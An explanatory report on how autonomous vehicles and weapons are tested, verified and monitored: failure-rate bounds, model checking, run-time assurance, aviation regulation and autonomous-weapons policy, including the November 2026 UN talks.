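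To find out how the planner copes when its model is wrong, engineers can simulate many missions with randomly varied currents, energy use and equipment failures. Suppose they run 300 and none fails. If the true failure rate is $p$ per mission, the chance of 300 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance is only 0.2% if $p$ is 2%, and about 5% if $p$ is 1%. Engineers can therefore set a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. For $n$ missions without a failure, the bound is

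$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

where the approximation works well when $n$ is large.

| Missions without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Engineers can run 30,000 missions in a simulator, but not on a ship. Testing alone can't demonstrate very low failure rates. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which is over 340,000 years. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), which examines the hazards of a hypothetical flight test, gives an even higher figure for assuring the safety of an autonomous control system, at hundreds of billions of hours.

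The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Suppose one real mission in 20 meets a current stronger than any in the simulator, and the vehicle always fails in it. Even if the vehicle fails in only 1% of the other missions, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or almost 6%. If a test mission fails and engineers correct the planner, the earlier successes were achieved with different software, so strictly the count of successes restarts from zero.

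Engineers can also search for failures instead of sampling missions at random. In adaptive stress testing, software repeatedly adjusts the test conditions to bring the vehicle closer to failure. This can find a rare failure much sooner, but it can't measure how often the vehicle fails, because the test missions are deliberately unusual.

### Goal-based control: proving what the vehicle will choose

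A vehicle that chooses its own goals may get into situations that no simulated mission included. A formal proof can cover every situation that a model can represent. In one method, model checking, software starts from the vehicle's initial state, follows every possible choice and event, and checks whether a rule holds in each state it reaches. NASA's taxonomy lists this method alongside theorem proving, which derives the rule logically from a description of the system.

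Suppose engineers want to prove that the survey vehicle never chooses a site it believes to be in the shipping lane. Their model might record:

- the battery level in whole units, from 0 to 100 (101 values)
- which of sites A to D the vehicle has visited (16 combinations)
- whether it is at the ship or at one of the sites A to E (6 places)
- whether it believes that site E has a leak, and whether it believes that site E is in the lane (4 combinations)

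This gives 101 × 16 × 6 × 4 = 38,784 states, few enough for a computer to check them all quickly. If any sequence of events can break the rule, the software finds one that engineers can replay. Otherwise, the rule holds in every state of the model. The same number of random simulations would be weaker evidence because they would repeat common situations and might miss rare ones.

However, the number of states grows as fast as the number of paths through a script. Twenty more yes-or-no facts would raise the number of states to about 41 billion.

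Model checking is also good at finding timing bugs like the Remote Agent's deadlock. Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders. A model checker checks all of them, while thousands of ordinary test runs may repeat the same few.

The proof about the shipping lane covers the vehicle's choice, given the information it has. If its chart misplaces the lane by a kilometre, the vehicle can obey the rule and still meet a tanker. The proof is still useful because it shows that the remaining danger lies in the chart and the sensors, which engineers can test separately. But it can't reveal a missing rule, and it applies to the real software only if the model describes that software accurately.

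Proving anything about a neural network is much harder. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes existing proof methods as impractical for complex spacecraft control because they work only for small state spaces and short periods. One reason is that these methods often calculate a range of possible outcomes at each step and feed it into the next, so overestimates compound. If each step overestimates the range by 10%, after 50 steps the range is $1.1^{50} \approx 117$ times too wide. The method then can't rule out a breach, even if the network would never cause one.

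### Testing a learned controller from simulator to orbit

Without a proof, Hobbs and colleagues relied on increasingly realistic tests. They trained a neural network to choose where a small satellite should point. The satellite's sensor had to stay within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

The team first ran thousands of simulations with simple physics, including combinatorial and adaptive stress tests, and then used a more detailed simulator. Next, they ran ten tests with the network on the spacecraft's processor, and eight that also included a copy of the satellite's control board. In both sets, the processor exchanged data with a simulated satellite instead of reading a recording. A recording doesn't respond to the network's decisions, so it can't show whether the network would recover after turning the satellite the wrong way.

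The ten processor tests exposed an error in how the software calculated pointing commands and showed that commands were arriving too often for the satellite to settle between turns. Small sets of tests are good at finding such mistakes, but they provide little evidence of reliability. Even eight perfect runs with the control board would leave an upper bound of 31% on the failure rate.

In orbit, the Sun moved close to the target direction, and the network turned the sensor away to protect it. After about 1,250 seconds the satellite no longer met its pointing requirement, but it kept the required distance from the Sun. When the team analysed the data afterwards, a separate "watchdog", a statistical model that predicts performance from the network's internal values, forecast worse performance from about 900 seconds, which would have given almost six minutes' warning.

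The ground tests closely matched the flight, but the team made the comparison afterward, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. It therefore tests the simulators' accuracy more than their ability to predict a flight. Hobbs and colleagues also left their results on safety overrides for a later paper.

### Run-time assurance

Those overrides are a form of run-time assurance, which reduces how much engineers have to prove about a complex controller. Instead of showing that it never makes a dangerous choice, they show that a simpler system will stop such a choice in time. It works like this:

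1. The complex controller, such as a planner or neural network, proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts whether the vehicle would stay within its safety limits.
3. If it would, the action goes ahead unchanged.
4. If it wouldn't, a switch gives control to a simple backup that engineers have already verified.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes this switching rule for satellites, where the main controller can be anything from a neural network to a human operator. But Ancel (2022), writing about small drones at NASA, requires the monitor to be independent of the system it watches, less complex and less likely to fail. The backup can be very limited, and according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), it doesn't have to do the same job as the main controller.

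In the survey, the backup only has to bring the vehicle home. Suppose the planner uses the badly chosen penalty of 0.5 points per unit and schedules a visit to site D after site E. The vehicle has 20 units left when it finishes at E, so the monitor overrides the planner and makes the vehicle return.

This is the battery rule again, now applied to a planner. Engineers don't have to examine every plan the planner might produce, because a vehicle that turns back at 20 units gets home with at least 10 left, whatever the plan. They only have to verify that the meter is accurate, that the journey home never takes more than 10 units and that the monitor reacts in time. If the vehicle uses half a unit a minute and the monitor checks every two minutes, the vehicle could turn back one unit late, so the limit should be 21.

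A vehicle that picks its own sites may also travel further away. If the journey home takes 14 units of energy, a vehicle that turns back with 20 left arrives with only 6. The monitor then has to predict the energy needed to return from the vehicle's current position. Hobbs and colleagues call a fixed limit "explicit" monitoring and this kind of prediction "implicit" monitoring. Prediction is more flexible, but it relies on a model of the currents, which engineers have to verify.

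Run-time assurance can't detect a mission that is safe but achieves nothing. The vehicle that takes 40 readings at one leak still returns with its 10 units, so it never triggers the monitor. A vehicle that enters a shipping lane won't trigger it either, unless someone has set the lane as a limit.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a check that is meant to close part of this gap. It describes earlier methods as focused on protecting the vehicle itself, for example from collisions, whereas the new check tests whether each command leaves enough budget to finish the mission. If the survey's operators require a visit to site B, the check would block a detour to site E after site A. The vehicle has 45 units after site A, and the detour would leave 20, all of which it needs for the return and the reserve, so it would have none left for site B. But people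 still have to specify that site B is essential, so the check can't correct a goal that they stated wrongly.

### Guardrails on a fighter jet

In September 2024, engineers and the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested run-time assurance on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test points over five flights, with limits on altitude, acceleration and position. A human pilot flew the jet and tried to break the limits.

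Their system blends the pilot's command with the backup's instead of switching between them:

$$u = (1 - \lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}$$

Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is almost zero and the pilot has full control. It rises to 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup, a level 180-degree turn, can still keep the jet safe. Suppose the pilot commands a roll of 30 degrees a second towards a forbidden area, the backup commands 10 degrees a second the other way, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. The combined command is 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 10 = −2, so the jet rolls away from the area at 2 degrees a second.

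The system completed all 14 test points and kept the jet within its altitude and position limits. But the jet exceeded the acceleration limits by fractions of a g, because the system capped only the command and the aircraft's response was more complicated than modeled. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

If the 14 test points had been a random sample of flights, they would put an upper bound of 19% on the failure rate. But the pilot was trying to cause a failure, so they are stronger evidence for these particular limits than a random sample would be. However, the mathematical guarantee depends on a simplified model that treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind. The tests also didn't include an AI pilot, which might push against the limits in ways that a person wouldn't.

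NASA has tested related methods on drones. Ancel (2024) describes flights in which onboard software assessed hazards and commanded manoeuvres to avoid them.

### What regulators accept as evidence

For a learned function, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence that the system works safely and reliably within a declared set of operating conditions. A good test score alone isn't enough, according to *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators. The evidence includes tests in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and records of how developers selected, labelled and checked the data. EASA reasons that a learned model's behaviour can't be separated from its data and training. Operators also need a way to detect declining performance once the system is in use.

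The amount of evidence needed depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. EASA suggests that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output. By that reasoning, a ground-based route planner would need less evidence if an independent check covered every route than if operators used its routes unchecked.

The declared conditions, or "operational design domain", also determine which data developers should collect, as Werner (2026) explains in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*. If the survey vehicle's domain included currents that raise energy use by up to 50%, its 300 simulated missions would have to cover that whole range. They would not show how the vehicle performs in a current that doubles its energy use.

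Most of this is not yet binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover systems that assist people or work with them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses when AVweb reported. A second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are also still developing a joint process standard for learned components, according to *GURU*.

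If the survey vehicle were an aircraft, choosing its own sites while out of contact would put it at EASA's Level 3, which covers systems that operate with little or no real-time human intervention. EASA first explored this level in a draft concept paper released for comment in June 2026. The draft also added reinforcement learning. A developer can use it to prepare evidence, but it isn't yet a settled standard.

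For vehicles on the Moon, *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (2025) proposes introducing autonomy in phases, with measured criteria for moving from one to the next. The proposal comes from researchers in industry, at a university and at NASA, and is not a regulator's rule. They expect the first machines to work alone, where the worst failure would destroy only the machine, and later ones to work near other equipment and astronauts, where a failure could injure someone.

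## What must people still do under each form?

Even a vehicle that passes every test needs people to tell it what to do before a mission and to work out afterwards how the mission went. What those jobs involve depends on the form of control:

| Form of control | Before the mission, people | After the mission, people |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Write and check every command | Check that the commands ran and had the predicted results |
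| Error-handling | Also set limits and choose a response to each fault | Also find out what triggered a response, and restart a vehicle that is in safe mode |
| Adaptive-planning | Describe the tasks, with their priorities, likely costs and limits | Work out which tasks the vehicle chose, and why |
| Goal-based | State the outcomes, how to measure them and what the vehicle must avoid | Also work out why the vehicle formed or dropped goals |

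If there is a radio link, people may also have to approve or veto decisions during the mission, as on Sheridan's scale.

### Writing commands and setting limits

People do most of the work on a script before it runs. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Cassini team planned the probe's path 10 years before its main mission at Saturn and drafted the commands two years before. About 20 weeks before the commands were due to run, the team began revising them to allow for new discoveries and changes in the instruments or path.

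Checking the results is simpler because the script and a good model of the craft predict most readings. A mismatch is a sign of trouble. If the survey's operators expect 60 units after site A and the log shows 55, they know that something used 5 extra units and roughly when.

With error handling, operators must also keep the rules' limits up to date. If the survey ship has to wait further away, someone has to raise the battery rule's 20-unit limit to cover the longer journey home. A forgotten update may go unnoticed until the vehicle needs the rule, as happened with *Hitomi*'s thruster settings.

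### Describing tasks and priorities

With a planner on board, operators supply the numbers that determine the order of the tasks instead of choosing the order themselves. The effects of changing a number can be hard to see.

Suppose scientists decide that site C is more important than they thought and raise its value from 6 points to 9. On a calm day the vehicle still visits A, B and C. But if a strong current means site A takes 45 units, the vehicle has 25 left for the other sites, and it now chooses C and D, for 14 points, over B and D, for 13. The scientists have given up site B on those days, and they won't find out if they only check the calm-day plan.

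Castano and colleagues spent two years at JPL studying how operators could handle problems like this. They reviewed the tools missions already use, identified what onboard planning would change, and designed a new workflow and prototype software to support it. They focused on planning and scheduling and left tools for onboard fault handling to later work.

In their design, scientists and engineers enter goals and priorities instead of a sequence of commands. Software then simulates many ways the mission could go, and people adjust the goals until they are happy with the range of results. The table applies the main planning tools to the survey, assuming a one-in-five chance of a current at site A:

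| Proposed tool | What people use it for | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Science planning | Seeing which observations are possible and which goals conflict | The vehicle can reach all four sites but can't afford them all |
| Metric specification | Defining what data would answer the scientific question | The edge of the leak, to within 100 metres |
| Task network | Entering tasks and the links between them | The sonar must be on before a measurement |
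| Variability specification | Stating how far conditions may differ from the plan | A 20% chance that site A takes 45 units |
| Outcome prediction | Grouping simulated missions by their results | A, B and C in 80% of missions, and A, B and D in 20% |
| Mission summary | Comparing a new plan with the old one | Raising C's value loses site B in 20% of missions |

### Working out why the vehicle acted

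A planner also makes the results harder to check. Castano and colleagues point out that a small change in the vehicle or its surroundings can lead to a very different day, even when nothing has gone wrong. In the survey, the plan to visit A, B and C uses the whole allowance. If site A takes 31 units instead of 30, only 39 are left, 1 too few to visit both B and C. The planner replaces C with D, and the vehicle comes home with 24 units instead of 10. Operators who compare this with the calm-day prediction will see that the vehicle skipped C and returned with 14 more units than expected.

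The opposite problem is more dangerous, because operators can miss a fault when the planner works around it. Suppose site A takes 45 units because a motor sticks for a while and then recovers. The planner switches to B and D, as it would in a current, and the vehicle returns with its 10 units and 23 points. The mission looks like a success, and the vehicle may go out again with a bad motor. To find the fault, operators have to ask why site A took so much energy and check whether there was a current at the time.

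To do this, they need the information the planner had when it made each decision. Castano and colleagues propose that the craft send back compact snapshots of the planner's state, even though the radio link is often slow. A reconstruction tool would then show what the craft did alongside the most similar simulated missions. Engineers who look after power, heating and data storage would need the same information, since readings from those systems depend on which tasks the planner chose.

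Early trials with users also suggested that missions would need an "autonomy engineer", who understands both the planner and traditional operations and can explain each to people who know only the other. This role would reduce the staff savings expected from autonomy by at least one job.

Spacecraft operators tested the whole design over several days by using mock-ups of the tools to run a simulated tour of Neptune and its moon Triton. The simulated craft made short flybys and communicated with long signal delays and little bandwidth. Castano and colleagues conclude that the exercise "largely validated" the design and that operators could command the craft and interpret its decisions with confidence.

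This is encouraging, but the team was judging tools it had designed itself, and the paper gives no success rates or comparison with existing tools. Confidence also doesn't establish accuracy, so a better test would hide a fault like the sticking motor in the data and count how many operators found it. It's unclear whether a busy team would explore so many outcomes every day, since Perseverance's operators settled on simulating only the most likely one.

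Goal-based control adds another difficulty, because a good decision can turn out badly. Suppose the survey vehicle goes to site E because it estimates a 69% chance of a leak, and finds nothing. If the estimate is right, this should happen on 31% of such visits, so one failure is only weak evidence against it. Three failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time ($0.31^3 \approx 0.03$) and would be a good reason to check the sensor's assumed false-alarm rate. Operators can only judge failures this way if the vehicle records the estimate as well as the result.

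### What happens to people's performance

Operators who leave more decisions to software may be less prepared when it fails. In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined the results of 18 experiments on this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance clearly improved and workload tended to fall, though the effect on workload was weaker. But when the automation failed, people with more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. The harm was most likely once automation went beyond helping people analyse information and began to help them select actions.

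Whether the trade is worthwhile depends partly on how often the automation fails. Suppose extra automation gains 2 points on a routine mission but loses 30 when it fails, because the operator takes longer to understand the problem. If it fails on a fraction $f$ of missions, it breaks even when

$$2(1-f) = 30f, \quad \text{so} \quad f = \frac{2}{32} = \frac{1}{16}.$$

If failures are rarer than that, the extra automation is better on average. But the average may be the wrong measure if one of those failures could destroy the vehicle.

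Researchers disagree about whether the pattern holds outside simplified experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning later looked for it among professional operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and reported that it was absent. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test the effect. The 18 experiments still justify caution, but a mission manager can't use them to predict how large the effect will be for experienced staff.

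These results apply only partly to a vehicle that nobody can reach in time. In a cockpit or control room, a person can take over within seconds, so a slow or confused response matters immediately. Under the ice, nobody can take over, so the vehicle has to rely on its own fault rules to survive until contact resumes. An operator's slow reactions make no difference during that time.

The finding about understanding seems more relevant. When contact resumes, the operators have to use an incomplete record to diagnose a vehicle whose decisions they didn't make. They have more time than a pilot and can ask other experts, which should help, but they may have no reason to look for a fault that the planner has worked around. They may also get less practice at writing scripts, which Perseverance's team still needs when the rover is in safe mode. All this extrapolates from people at consoles to people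 planning the next day's work, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

Some vehicles are in contact with their operators only part of the time. *Hitomi*'s ground staff had three contacts in which to notice that the satellite was pointing the wrong way. The experiments apply most directly to drones, armed or unarmed, that have a live link and an operator who is supposed to step in.

### Who is responsible for an armed vehicle?

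The main US policy on armed vehicles is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. Under this directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. How the vehicle plans its route makes no difference to these definitions, so the four forms of control don't settle its legal class:

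| Vehicle | How it plans its movements | Class under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that flies a fixed route and attacks any radar matching a stored pattern | Scripted | Autonomous weapon |
| A drone that finds its own way to a building that a person has selected | Adaptive-planning or goal-based | Semi-autonomous weapon |
| The survey submersible, choosing its own sites | Goal-based | None, because the directive excludes unarmed vehicles |

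*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), from the Turkish broadcaster News, points out that not all autonomous weapons use AI. The radar-hunting drone, for example, needs nothing more sophisticated than a conditional command.

The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, says in its *Defense Primer* (2026) that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. A person therefore doesn't have to approve every attack. The *Defense Primer* adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

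The directive requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to use it with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. For an autonomous weapon, they have to make much of that judgement before they know exactly what it will attack. The design must also keep each attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't do that, it has to break off or get further instructions from an operator. Without a radio link it can only break off, which is an error-handling rule like the survey vehicle's early return.

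Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before forces can field them. Exceptions include supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks and target equipment rather than people. An approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions or targets change so much that the original approval no longer covers them. Replacing a script with a planner might therefore require another review.

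These rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. As of late November, the 2023 wording still seems to be the latest public version.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should also cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. Suppose a program at headquarters recommends attacking a building, an officer accepts after a few seconds, and a drone attacks it. The drone is semi-autonomous under the directive because a person formally selected the target, even though the program did most of the selecting. The experiments on automation suggest that this arrangement is worrying, since the harm was most likely where software helped people choose actions.

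US targeting doctrine is also moving towards more automation. A revision approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require it.

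### The United Nations talks in November 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but existing humanitarian law applies to them. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The Romanian outlet Prompt Media reports in *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) that, in the UN's view, states and the people involved remain responsible because they can't transfer responsibility to a machine.

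Countries have discussed new rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it should be legally binding. A review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November then had to decide what to do with them.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine, which is at war, was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a binding protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with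 Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the others. The form of control would matter more under a ban on unpredictable weapons than it does under the US directive, because a vehicle that forms its own goals is generally harder to predict than one that follows a list. But a weapon that follows a fixed route could still be unpredictable. The scripted drone in the table attacks any radar that matches its pattern, and its operator may not know which radars it will meet.

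The talks ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and urged governments to act on the previous month's resolution, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

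The convention works by consensus, so a large majority can't adopt a treaty over the objections of a few members. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials think governments should be prepared to consider a process outside the convention.
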